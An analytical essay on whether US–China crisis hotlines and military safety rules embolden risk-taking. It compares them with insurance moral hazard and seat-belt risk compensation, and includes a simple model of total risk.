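# The moral hazard objection to crisis hotlines and confidence-building measures

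## Crisis-management mechanisms and the objection to them

A crisis-management mechanism is any standing arrangement between rivals to prevent, contain or end a crisis. The best known is the hotline, a communication link that governments or militaries set up in advance for urgent messages. Other examples are rules for warships and aircraft that meet at close quarters, and regular talks between defence officials. Some of these arrangements are also confidence-building measures, which make one side's conduct more predictable to the other, for example by giving notice of an exercise. The moral hazard objection is that such arrangements make governments more willing to cause crises by making crises safer. The term comes from insurance, where moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss.

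The argument today centres on the United States and China. Washington has asked Beijing for crisis-management mechanisms since the 1990s, and was still asking in November 2025. That month, TRT World's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels to ease tensions* reported that Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, had written that he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to set up military channels "to deconflict and de-escalate any problems that arise". Beijing usually objects that such mechanisms make risky behaviour easier, which *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026), by the China scholars Freeman and McFarland, compares to a seat belt helping a speeding driver to speed.

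That exchange no longer describes everything the two governments do. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, their militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). By mid-November the American side was hesitating. China had proposed the memorandum and was keen to have it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much it should cover, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in Russian by Kommersant's *SCMP*. A few days later Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported Xi's call for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms, but no signed memorandum. A government convinced that every such mechanism emboldens its rival would be unlikely to propose one. But Freeman and McFarland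 offer an interpretation that would reconcile that conviction with the proposal, which is that Beijing values negotiating these mechanisms, as a way to repair relations after a rupture, more than it values using them in a crisis.

### Three kinds of mechanism

*Risky Competition* (2022), a report by the conflict-prevention organisation International Crisis Group, sorts the US–China mechanisms into communication links, rules for safe encounters, and defence dialogues, each of which removes a different danger at a different moment.

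A communication link is most useful once something has gone wrong. If two ships collide and neither government knows whether the other side meant it, a call lets one leader ask and the other explain before either acts on a guess. Stokes and Cooper (2020), in *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms*, describe the purpose as dispelling misperceptions about intentions and actions. The medium also matters. The first hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, was a teletype machine. It printed text, so leaders had time to read and did not have to rely on live translation.

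A link can also prevent a crisis from starting. In the autumn of 2020, talk spread in Beijing that the United States was about to attack Chinese outposts in the Spratly Islands, in the South China Sea. US defence officials learned of the worry, called their counterparts and told them the analysis was wrong. A former Pentagon official told International Crisis Group that the Chinese officials replied that this information was extremely important.

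Rules and notifications take effect earlier than hotlines. Under the rules, captains and pilots are to talk to the foreign crew, keep a safe distance and avoid certain manoeuvres, such as simulated attacks. The aim is to reduce accidents and acts that the other crew could misread. Notifications cover larger movements. A government that has heard about an exercise beforehand is less likely to mistake it for the start of a war. Neither measure depends on a hotline call, and in principle the rules can still govern encounters at sea when governments are not speaking.

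Dialogues are slower. Officials meet, often once a year, to explain policy, review how the rules have worked and correct each other's assumptions. International Crisis Group describes an unofficial exercise that exposed one such assumption. American and Chinese experts played through the shooting-down of a US reconnaissance aircraft over a Chinese live-fire drill. Only the Chinese team knew from the set-up that the shot was an accident. In the first call the Chinese players gave few details, because they assumed that the Americans already had the facts. The Americans took this for concealment and began to wonder whether the shot was deliberate. Only a direct question cleared up the misunderstanding. In real crises, however, dialogues are often the first contacts to be cancelled. Both governments, Beijing in particular, have called off meetings as an easy form of protest, so contact stops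 when it would be most useful.

### What the United States and China have

Six military arrangements recur in the argument.

| Mechanism | Year | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline | 1998 | A secure telephone link between the two presidents |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | 1998 | Almost yearly talks between military officials on safety at sea and in the air |
| Defense Telephone Link | 2008 | A secure line for scheduled calls between senior defence officials, with video since 2015 |
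| Memorandum on notification of major military activities | 2014 | A non-binding understanding that each side will tell the other about such activities |
| Memorandum on rules of behaviour | 2014 | Non-binding rules for encounters at sea, with an annex of 2015 for encounters in the air |
| Crisis Communications Working Group | 2020 | Talks on how to communicate in a crisis and how to prevent one |

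All of these mechanisms have limits. According to International Crisis Group, the terms of the Defense Telephone Link require a side to request a call at least 48 hours ahead and give the other side 24 hours to respond. At the Chinese end, the request goes first to an intermediary office under the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The rules of behaviour let "safe distance" vary with visibility, traffic and other hazards. Experts in both countries also agree that the rules do not extend to either country's territorial sea. This is a serious gap because American warships on freedom-of-navigation operations, which contest maritime claims Washington considers unlawful, often meet Chinese vessels in waters that China counts as its territorial sea and the United States does not. The rules therefore offer the least protection where friction is greatest, which somewhat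 limits how much boldness anyone could sensibly draw from them.

The working group convened in 2020 and had not met again by May 2022, according to International Crisis Group. It held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2–3 November 2026, where officials discussed additional channels, according to the Department of War's account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

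Part of the difficulty is that the two governments want different things from these talks. Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* is a manual for American officials that draws on more than 15 years of simulations and dialogues with Chinese participants. It reports that American officials want procedures that keep a crisis from escalating once it has begun, while Chinese officials want to discuss what causes crises, by which they mean American policy. Experts from both countries have accepted a set of crisis guidelines in unofficial talks, but as of August 2026 the working group had not reached a final agreement on them. Both concerns can appear in a single Chinese statement. Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026) reported that after safety talks in Hawaii in May 2026, the Chinese navy agreed that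 contact between the militaries helps front-line troops avoid miscalculation, but also condemned "close-in reconnaissance and harassment targeting China".

### The objection in four premises

Stokes and Cooper, who favour better communication with Beijing, trace the logic of the objection to Thomas Schelling, the theorist of nuclear strategy. Schelling analysed brinkmanship, which means pressing a rival by raising a shared danger that neither side fully controls. His phrase for it was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government need not threaten to start a war, which the rival might not believe. It can start something that might get out of hand. But the same danger also weighs on the government that does the pressing. Take part of it away, with a hotline or a rule, and pressing becomes cheaper. Step by step, the argument runs:

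1. Fear of an uncontrolled crisis restrains an actor.
2. The mechanism reduces that fear.
3. The actor therefore takes more risk.
4. The added risk outweighs the safety gained.

All four conditions have to hold. The first is less obvious than it looks, because cost, law, allies and domestic opinion also restrain governments, and where these are the main restraints, a crisis mechanism has little to weaken. Nor can a hotline remove a fear that an actor does not have. The Quincy Institute manual finds that military doctrine in both countries prizes the initiative, and that each side tends to believe it can control escalation in certain high-stakes crises. Leaders who already believe this may be dangerous, but not because they have a hotline.

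Premise 2 is ambiguous between two kinds of fear. A government may fear losing control of a crisis it has provoked, which is a reason for caution. It may also fear that its rival is about to attack, which can instead lead it to go on alert, send reinforcements, or perhaps strike first. The American calls of autumn 2020 addressed the fear of attack. A mechanism that relieved only that fear would calm both sides without making either bolder. The objection holds only if mechanisms relieve the fear of losing control, and most real ones presumably relieve both fears to some extent.

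Premise 3 moves the argument from states of mind to conduct. Nobody can directly observe risk appetite (how much danger an actor accepts for a given gain), so the evidence has to come from what ships, aircraft and governments do when a mechanism is introduced or lapses. If a navy would have sailed the same patrols without the mechanism, then the mechanism has made those patrols safer without making the navy bolder.

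The conclusion does not follow from the third premise without the fourth, because more risk-taking does not necessarily mean more danger. If a rule halves the danger of each encounter and the number of encounters rises by a tenth, everyone is still safer. International Crisis Group gives the existing mechanisms some credit for the absence of any major incident since 2001, when a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided, though it concedes that their effect is difficult to measure. A government can still object to such a rule without relying on the fourth premise. If Beijing wants fewer American patrols off its coast, a rule that makes patrolling easier is a loss to Beijing even if no one ever gets hurt. That complaint is about who benefits from the added safety, and it gives no reason to think that war has become more likely.

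The argument has three versions. In the Chinese version, hotlines and clear rules of encounter make American forces less restrained near China. In the American version, which Stokes and Cooper put forward, Beijing may push harder with gray-zone actions if it is confident that the US military will not escalate. Gray-zone actions are coercion below the level likely to bring an armed response. The AI version concerns a line for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two presidents agreed to establish this line in September 2026. The objection is that it might provide an excuse for AI racing, which means developing advanced AI faster than is advisable for safety, for fear that a rival will get there first.

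### "It emboldens" and "it does not work"

Critics of US–China hotlines often make a different complaint, that nobody answers them. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the Chinese president Jiang Zemin took about a week to accept Bill Clinton's call. After the 2001 collision, calls from the US embassy went largely unanswered for twelve hours. Freeman and McFarland add that the American defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could not reach their counterparts during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and that Beijing refused the secretary's call in February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon. Michael Swaine, who led the American side of the simulations behind the Quincy Institute manual, wrote in War on the Rocks that the existing measures, though useful, would almost certainly prove "woefully inadequate" in a future crisis.

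This complaint is in tension with the moral hazard objection. A hotline that nobody trusts can hardly embolden anyone, because it doesn't reduce fear, as premise 2 requires. Someone who claims both that Beijing never answers the hotline and that the hotline makes Beijing reckless needs to explain how both can be true.

Premise 2 depends on what an actor expects of the mechanism, and those expectations can be wrong. A government that trusts a hotline may take extra risks and discover only in the crisis that the line doesn't work. This is the worst combination, because the risk has increased without any gain in safety. Freeman and McFarland suspect that experience with the Soviet hotline taught American officials to expect swift replies from Beijing. After more than two decades of contrary evidence, officials would have little reason to keep expecting them.

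Trust may also rest on the parts of these mechanisms that do work. The Pentagon counted two high-level calls over the Defense Telephone Link in 2017 and seven in 2020, so the line had regular use even if it failed in emergencies. The rules of behaviour don't depend on anyone answering a call, so a captain could rely on them, and sail a little closer, while thinking the hotline worthless.

The silence could also be a consequence of the objection. If Beijing believes that a dependable line would embolden Washington, keeping the line undependable is a sensible precaution. Freeman and McFarland make this connection, but they and International Crisis Group also give more ordinary reasons. Chinese officials cannot say anything of substance until the top leadership has settled its position, and some may think that calling first means accepting blame. Freeman and McFarland relay a proposal by the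 risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text-only hotline on which a lower-level official could acknowledge a message without formally replying. That would help if the bureaucracy is slow to decide, but would do very little if the government is deliberately ignoring calls.

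## Moral hazard, risk compensation and emboldenment

The moral hazard objection takes its name from insurance, but its reasoning is closer to an argument in the economics of road safety, that people drive more dangerously in safer cars. Economists have studied whether this happens for about fifty years, so there is some evidence on it.

### Moral hazard in insurance

A householder whose fire policy covers the full value of the house loses no money if it burns down. Checking the wiring still takes time and effort, but most of the financial benefit now goes to the insurer. Some householders will take less care as a result, and the insurer can't easily tell which ones.

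In *Moral Hazard and Optimal Commodity Taxation*, Arnott and Stiglitz define moral hazard broadly, as occurring whenever insurance, explicit or implicit, changes the probability of the event it covers. In other work, they argue that it arises when nobody can perfectly monitor the precautions people take and insured people do not bear the full consequences of their actions.

The modern theory of moral hazard grew out of an exchange about medical insurance. Kenneth Arrow asked in 1963 why the market did not offer complete insurance against the cost of treatment. Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that complete cover might not be the best arrangement, according to Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*. A patient who pays nothing for treatment has reason to use more of it, and everyone's premiums then have to cover the extra. Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, analysed separately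 the cases where the insurer can and cannot observe how careful a customer is.

An insurer who can't observe how careful customers are can leave part of the loss with them, usually by making them pay the first part of any claim, called the deductible. President George W. Bush's plan for health savings accounts required high deductibles partly to reduce moral hazard (Healthcare Economist, 2006). An insurer who can observe care can also charge less for it, for example by giving a discount for sprinklers. Policies also exclude some losses, such as fires that the owner starts. *On the Road Again*, a study of traffic deaths and minimum car insurance, describes incomplete cover and closer monitoring as only partial solutions.

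### Why a hotline is not insurance

A hotline does not compensate anyone for losses. If a collision in the South China Sea grew into a war, China and the United States would both lose ships, people and trade, and neither could pass its losses on to anyone else. In insurance terms, each government has a deductible equal to its whole loss. A working hotline reduces the chance of that loss for both governments.

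Hidden conduct is mostly absent too. Navies track each other's ships and aircraft, and governments publicly object to passages they dislike. But a government can't see why its rival ordered a patrol, or how far the rival's leaders would go if something went wrong.

Even implicit insurance, which Arnott and Stiglitz include in their broad definition, requires someone to absorb the loss, as a government does when it rescues a failing bank. An ally that a government expects to join its war comes much closer to that role than a crisis hotline does, so the broad definition gives little support for calling a hotline insurance.

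The insurance analogy partly holds. A call can only settle a crisis if the rival answers and agrees to a settlement, so a government that starts a crisis may keep what it has gained while its rival backs down to keep the peace. This shifts a loss to the rival, although, unlike an insurer, the rival never agreed to cover it and can refuse next time. The leaders who order a patrol are also usually not on the ship. But leaders sent other people into danger long before hotlines existed, and a hotline doesn't obviously increase the share of the loss that falls on others.

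Insurance remedies for moral hazard apply only loosely here. A deductible would add nothing where each side already bears its own losses. The closest equivalent to an exclusion is the gap in the US–China rules of behaviour for territorial seas, which gives American captains a reason to be cautious where Beijing most wants them to be.

### Risk compensation and Peltzman's study

Risk compensation, which can occur without an insurer, means taking more risk because a safety device has made an activity less dangerous to oneself. The idea is older than seat-belt laws. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) quotes a passage on brakes from about 1939. According to the passage, better brakes shorten a car's stopping distance, but the driver soon learns the new distance and leaves a correspondingly smaller gap, so the brakes do not in themselves make driving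 safer.

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, made the argument famous in 1975. He studied the safety features that the US government had made compulsory in new cars in the 1960s. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, these included seat belts, an energy-absorbing steering column, a stronger windshield, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Peltzman reasoned that a driver in a hurry weighs the time saved by speeding against the expected harm from a crash. If crashes become less harmful, driving faster becomes worth the risk, even though the driver would still suffer any injuries.

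In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman and Strong recount that Peltzman had a research assistant estimate what the death rate would have been without the safety rules and compare it with the actual rate. The assistant could find no benefit. Peltzman concluded that the rules had caused more accidents but made them less harmful, so the number of drivers killed had not changed. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) describes his finding slightly differently, as fewer deaths inside cars offset by more deaths outside them. The difference affects the analogy because a driver who speeds and dies is harmed by his own choice, whereas a pedestrian he kills gained nothing from the speeding.

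Compensation can be absent, partial or complete, and only complete compensation would make a safety device useless. Peltzman did not always claim that it was complete. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a monograph from the same year, found the evidence broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking". Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also found some compensation, but judged that the engineering benefits of the devices appeared to far outweigh it. Peltzman later called the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it, but he still defends the theory. He says his critics accept that people respond to safety devices but dispute how much.

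### What seat-belt laws did to driving

Pedestrian and cyclist deaths can be used to measure how drivers respond to seat belts. Belts don't protect people outside the car, so if belts make drivers careless, these deaths should rise as more drivers buckle up.

Cohen and Einav applied this test to the 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997 in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003). New York passed the first belt law in December 1984, and by 1997 every other state except New Hampshire had followed. Because states passed their laws at different times, Cohen and Einav could compare changes in a state that had just passed one with changes elsewhere.

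People are more likely to wear seat belts where and when driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison makes belts appear to increase deaths. When Cohen and Einav ran such a comparison, higher belt use was associated with more deaths, both inside and outside cars. They argue that this bias explains why some earlier researchers had found risk compensation. To avoid it, they used only the part of belt use that seat belt laws could predict, reasoning that the dates of the laws depended on legislative politics and not on recent road deaths.

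The apparent compensation then disappeared. A 10 per cent rise in belt use cut deaths among people in cars by about 1.3 per cent. Deaths among people outside cars, a group in which Cohen and Einav include motorcyclists, fell by an estimated 0.4 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error runs from a fall of nearly 3 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent, so some compensation remains possible. But about 35,000 people a year died inside cars and about 5,000 outside them, so even with a 2 per cent rise in deaths outside cars, the increase in belt use would have caused roughly 100 deaths there while preventing about 470 inside.

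One of their results, however, seemed to suggest risk compensation. Some states have primary enforcement, which lets police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, while others have secondary enforcement, which allows a fine only after a stop for something else. In one version of the analysis, primary enforcement was associated with nearly 9 per cent more deaths among people outside cars. The association disappeared in another version, and Cohen and Einav suspected an unexplained cause other than careless driving.

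Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the original results and added 22 years of data, during which 21 states moved from secondary to primary enforcement. They also used a newer method that lets a law's effect differ between states and over time. Primary enforcement was associated with 5 to 9 per cent fewer deaths among people in cars, and the main results showed no change in deaths among people outside cars. Some alternative calculations hint at compensation. When they gave populous states more weight, a move to primary enforcement was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions.

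Compensation could also be hidden in the figures for people inside cars, since careless driving kills them too. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) contrast crash tests and crash records, which suggest that seat belts prevent some 40 to 60 per cent of deaths, with modern studies of state laws, which find reductions of 4 to 9 per cent. They attribute the higher figures to methods that look only at crashes and ignore how drivers behave. They acknowledge that the studies do not all estimate the same thing, but deny that this explains the difference.

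Seat-belt laws probably reduce deaths by less than crash tests suggest in good part because they get only some additional people to wear belts. In Cohen and Einav's data, belt use without a law averaged about 30 per cent, and primary enforcement added about 22 percentage points. If belts prevent 45 per cent of deaths among wearers and nobody drives differently, such a law should reduce deaths in cars by about 11 per cent. The observed reduction was 5 to 9 per cent, or about half to four-fifths of that.

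Compensation might account for some of the shortfall. The laws may also have mainly persuaded careful people, who were already unlikely to crash. Carpenter and Stehr found the opposite, at least among teenagers. According to a passage from their paper quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Mandatory Seat Belt Laws* (2008), the laws had larger effects on those most likely to be in accidents, such as drinkers, and cut traffic deaths by 8 per cent.

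The better studies of seat belts rule out complete compensation and are consistent with anything from none to a modest amount. Other devices may differ, since Maheshri and Winston cite their own earlier research in which riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. They also report that newer driver-assistance systems cut accidents by 11 to 14 per cent. Some drivers may well speed because they are wearing a belt, but seat belt laws still saved lives overall. The seat belt is therefore a poor example for anyone arguing that safety devices mainly help the reckless, as Beijing argues about crisis mechanisms.

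### From drivers to governments

Emboldenment occurs when a state becomes more willing to provoke or resist a rival because it expects a crisis to stay under control. It resembles risk compensation, except that the danger comes from an opponent who also reacts. A hotline that makes one government more willing to press its rival may make the rival more willing to refuse, and a crisis between them could last longer than either expected. In brinkmanship, states can also use the shared danger to put pressure on each other, while drivers gain nothing from frightening other motorists.

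These differences make it unwise to apply any estimate from the road studies to hotlines. Cohen and Einav could compare fifty-one jurisdictions that adopted laws at different times, with tens of thousands of deaths a year, while the US–China relationship is a single case in which a major collision is rare. But the selection problem they faced also applies to hotlines. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and if governments generally act after a scare, hotlines will tend to appear in dangerous relationships, just as seat belts did on dangerous roads. Governments may also sign agreements when relations are already improving, which would make the agreements look more effective than they are. A simple count of crises with and without a hotline can therefore mislead in either direction.

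The comparison with seat belts suits hotlines better than it suits rules of encounter. A belt leaves the driver free to go faster, but a rule about distance and manoeuvres restricts the dangerous behaviour itself, so it works more like a speed limit. Cohen and Einav found that speed limits of 70 miles an hour or more were associated with death rates about 9 per cent higher among people in cars and 19 per cent higher among people outside them. They included speed limits only as a control, so these estimates are rougher than those for belts, but they suggest that limits on conduct can do some good even among people who would like to ignore them. A government can still respond to safer encounters by ordering more of them, but its pilots can't fly closer without breaking the rule.

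### False security, legitimation and substitution

Critics of crisis-management mechanisms are often worried about something other than emboldenment. They may mean a false sense of security, where users believe the device is stronger than it is. American officials expected that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav's estimate was about 1,500 to 3,000. A state that raised its speed limit because of the official figure would have overestimated the safety it had gained from belts. Unlike risk compensation, which can be a sensible response to a real improvement, false security is a mistake that better information can correct.

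Legitimation occurs when a safety rule implies that the activity is acceptable. A lifeguard's chair on a beach suggests that people may swim there, and it can attract swimmers who never thought the water was dangerous. Legitimation does not require anyone to become less afraid, so it does not depend on the first two premises of the moral hazard objection. Similarly, an agreement on how to intercept reconnaissance aircraft could imply that reconnaissance flights are normal. A government that regards the flights as wrongful would lose something by signing, even if the number of flights stayed the same and every pilot returned safely.

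Substitution occurs when a hotline or confidence-building measure replaces a stronger measure. Two governments might install a hotline, tell their publics that they have dealt with the problem, and stop negotiating about the patrols that cause it. Neither has become more willing to take risks, but the danger is greater than it would have been if they had agreed to patrol less. The hotline is a substitute only if they would otherwise have reached that agreement, which is difficult to determine.

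### Telling the effects apart

Suppose that two governments have a working hotline that both trust, and one begins to send ships closer to the other's coast because it expects a call to settle any accident. This is risk compensation, and it is also emboldenment because the state is pressing a rival. A rise in patrols after the line opened would be weak evidence for it, since patrols might have increased anyway. Planning papers in which officials cite the line as a reason to go ahead would be much stronger evidence, as would a fall in patrols whenever the line broke down, provided that relations had not worsened at the same time. Even if the line did lead to more patrols, it might have reduced the total risk by making each one much safer.

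If governments trust a hotline that would fail in a crisis, they have a false sense of security. Until it fails, they would behave just as they would with a reliable line, so counting patrols would not reveal the problem. An investigator would need to compare what officials expect of the line with how it performs. A contingency plan might show, for example, that they assume an answer within an hour. Unannounced test calls would show how the line performs before a crisis occurs. They would also help correct the problem, because officials whose test calls went unanswered would probably stop relying on the line.

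A rule for safe interception that both air forces obey is harder to classify. If the government flying the reconnaissance missions orders more of them because of the rule, that is risk compensation, though flight records would show only the increase and not the reason for it. If the number of flights stays the same but diplomats start to cite the rule as proof that the other side accepts the flights, the effect is legitimation. If talks about reducing the flights had been making progress and stopped once the rule was in place, substitution is the more likely explanation. The rule may also have none of these effects and simply make the same flights safer.

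The closest match to moral hazard is a mechanism that protects only one side. Suppose a coastguard promises never to use force against a rival's fishing fleet and gets no such promise in return. The fleet can now push further into disputed waters while the coastguard's country bears more of the harm, in lost catch and damaged boats. The fleet itself is also in less danger, so risk compensation is at work. To show moral hazard, a study would have to find that the added harm fell on the country that made the promise. That country's own fishing boats, which the promise does not protect, would be a useful comparison, like pedestrians in the seat-belt studies. If the protected fleet grew bolder and these boats did not, the promise would be a plausible cause, though perhaps because the fleet's government saw it as a sign of weakness. The coastguard could respond as an insurer might, by making the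 promise conditional on how the fleet behaves.

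## When a lower risk of escalation raises the total danger

A government that can bear a shared danger longer than its rival may win a dispute, because the rival gives way first. A hotline that reduces the danger can therefore affect who wins as well as how likely the dispute is to end in war. It can also affect how many disputes there are. If there are more, total risk, the chance of catastrophe over all of a government's risky acts, may rise even though each act is safer.

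### Danger as a means of pressure

According to Arms Control Wonk (2017), Adlai Stevenson coined the word "brinkmanship" in the 1950s, after the US secretary of state John Foster Dulles described a form of deterrence that involved going "to the brink". In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes the brink as a slope that gets steeper on the way down, rather than the usual cliff edge where a person can stand firmly and decide whether to jump. Someone standing on the slope may slip despite his best efforts and drag down the rival who is roped to him.

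Schelling used the slope to get around a credibility problem, since a rival might not believe a threat to start a war that would ruin both sides. If tension rises and American forces go on alert whenever Moscow acts aggressively, a false alarm or a mistaken order is more likely to set off a war. That risk can deter Soviet leaders even if they do not believe Washington would ever choose war. Schelling compares getting away with aggression once to surviving a single play of Russian roulette, which is no reason to think the game is safe.

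Schelling's simplest example is a rowing boat. If one passenger says "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe him, but may well row if he starts rocking the boat. Schelling also imagines a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a known chance of starting a total war each time. Its owner cannot stop it until the rival complies. The daily chance has to be small, because otherwise war might destroy both countries before the rival had time to give in. A 1 per cent risk of disaster each week would put roughly the same pressure on the rival as steady weekly damage worth 1 per cent of the disaster.

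A threat that risks war works only if the danger is real and both sides bear it, so making the threat safer can weaken it. Schelling considers threatening a rival with a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war if the rival goes ahead. A smaller chance would be safer for the government making the threat, but it would also give the rival less to fear. As Schelling puts it, "it may degrade the threat to put too much safety in it". Bracken (1988) raises the same concern in the title *Do we really want to eliminate the chance of accidental war?*

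As a general rule, Schelling wanted the chance of inadvertent war kept as low as possible, especially when forces are on alert, though he thought that pushing it below some level might create worse dangers. In an example from his next chapter, an armed householder meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. This danger is of no use to either of them, so a way to talk would help both without removing any useful pressure.

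### Doubts about Schelling's account

Some doubt that the black box solves the credibility problem. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* describes the problem as still unsolved. One reason for doubt is that a leader still has to decide to create the risk, and a leader who would never choose nuclear war may not choose a 5 per cent chance of it either.

Evidence from the Cuban Missile Crisis suggests that leaders sometimes use the risk of nuclear war to influence an adversary. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who concluded that leading officials believed a nuclear war could start without a cold-blooded decision by either side. They accepted some risk of war and deliberately used it to affect Soviet choices. Trachtenberg and Richard Betts took Schelling's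 theory to mean that leaders should be eager to run risks, which the record did not show. Powell replies that the theory doesn't require eagerness, since leaders can hate raising the risk and still hate backing down more.

Another criticism is that accidents are not the only source of risk. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott 2023) also names failures of self-control. A frightened or humiliated leader may do something that no calculation of costs and benefits would recommend. Schelling himself wrote, in a 1960 article carried by Air & Space Forces Magazine, that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war", and that the remedy must therefore include constraints on decisions. If much of the danger comes from leaders losing self-control, a hotline removes only part of it, and presumably weakens the pressure less than Schelling's remark about safety might suggest.

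A government may also be able to pressure a rival without relying on shared danger. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a government can coerce a nuclear-armed rival by threatening limited conventional success if it has a military option that would work without exceeding the level of escalation it is willing to accept. The danger of escalation is an obstacle for this government, whereas Schelling's boat-rocker uses it to apply pressure. A good crisis mechanism would therefore weaken the boat-rocker and strengthen a government that relies on superior forces. The moral hazard objection is mostly about the second kind of government.

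### The stability–instability paradox

In 1965, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described a related idea, the stability–instability paradox, in which stability at the nuclear level can lead to more violence below it. Once two rivals each have nuclear forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate, neither can gain from starting a nuclear war, so the nuclear balance is stable. But a threat to answer a small attack with nuclear weapons then becomes hard to believe, and either side may feel freer to fight or coerce the other with conventional forces.

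The paradox depends on states being sure that a border war will stay conventional, while Schelling's threat depends on their fear that it might not. Snyder was writing about the survival of missiles and bombers, but a hotline could supply some of the same confidence, since leaders who expect to be able to stop a conventional clash may be more willing to start one.

Robert Jervis, who restated the paradox in the 1980s, thought it was easy to exaggerate. Even when neither side wants nuclear war, no one can guarantee that a conventional war between nuclear powers will stay limited. The nuclear danger therefore restrains smaller fights to some extent, which Snyder had also acknowledged. On this view, the paradox describes a tendency whose strength depends on how confident leaders are that a war will stay limited.

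A lower risk of escalation makes it safer for the defender to resist, as well as for the challenger to attack. A challenger who expects firmer resistance may decide not to attack.

### A small model

A simple model can show when safer operations raise total risk. Its numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real navy.

A government chooses how many provocative operations to run in a year, x. Each one brings it a benefit, b. Operations also use up ships, money and goodwill, and each costs more than the one before, which the term cx²/2 represents. Each has a chance r of leading to catastrophe, and a catastrophe would cost the government L. Its payoff is

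bx − cx²/2 − rxL

The government keeps adding operations for as long as one more is worth it. One more brings b, uses up cx in resources and adds an expected loss of rL. The best number is therefore

x = (b − rL)/c

If rL is greater than b, the government runs no operations. Otherwise, when r is small, total risk is about rx, or r(b − rL)/c.

Let b be 10, c be 1 and L be 1,000. The last column of the table shows what would happen if policy held the number of operations at two, regardless of the danger.

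| Chance of catastrophe per operation | Operations chosen | Total risk | Total risk with operations fixed at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 2 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.2% | 8 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 0.9% | 0.2% |

A mechanism that cuts the danger of each operation from 0.8 to 0.5 per cent raises total risk by more than half, because the government more than doubles its operations. A mechanism that cuts the danger to 0.1 per cent lowers total risk, even though the government runs nine operations instead of two. If the number of operations stayed fixed, any cut in the danger of each one would lower total risk.

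As the danger of each operation increases from zero, total risk rises and then falls, returning to zero at a danger of 1 per cent, when the government stops running operations. Total risk peaks where rL equals half of b, which here means a danger of 0.5 per cent. Below the peak, any further improvement in safety lowers total risk. Above it, a small improvement raises total risk, and only a large one brings it below its starting level. From 0.8 per cent, the mechanism has to cut the danger of each operation by more than three-quarters, to below 0.2 per cent, to reduce total risk.

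With no danger, this government would run ten operations, and total risk is highest when it runs five. As a rough test of the objection, then, added safety can raise total risk only if fear of catastrophe is keeping the government below half the operations it would otherwise run. A navy that already patrols nearly as often as its ships and budget allow is well above that level, so making its patrols safer would make war less likely. The one-half threshold depends on the shape of the model. More generally, total risk rises only when the number of operations grows by a larger factor than the danger of each one shrinks. If a hotline halves the danger of each operation, the number of operations has to more than double for total risk to rise.

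The government's payoff is 2 at 0.8 per cent and 12.5 at 0.5 per cent, after allowing for the greater chance of catastrophe. The government is therefore right, by its own values, to run the extra operations. Because nobody in the model makes a mistake, this is risk compensation and not false security.

### A sincere objection to a safer world

The number of operations also matters to the rival of the government that runs them. Suppose a catastrophe would do the rival 1,000 units of harm too, and each operation does it some smaller harm through the loss of secrets, prestige or control of nearby waters.

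A mechanism that lowers the danger per operation from 0.8 to 0.1 per cent cuts the rival's expected loss from catastrophe from 16 to 9, even though the rival now faces nine operations instead of two. But if each of the seven extra operations does the rival more than 1 unit of other harm, which is only a tenth of what an operation is worth to the government running it, the rival is worse off overall. It then has a good reason to refuse the mechanism, even though the mechanism makes war less likely for both countries.

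Chinese officials could therefore sincerely object to a hotline that made war less likely. An American official could prove that it did without answering their objection, because their objection would be about who gains leverage, not total risk. The rival loses on both total risk and leverage only in the middle case, where the danger is 0.5 per cent.

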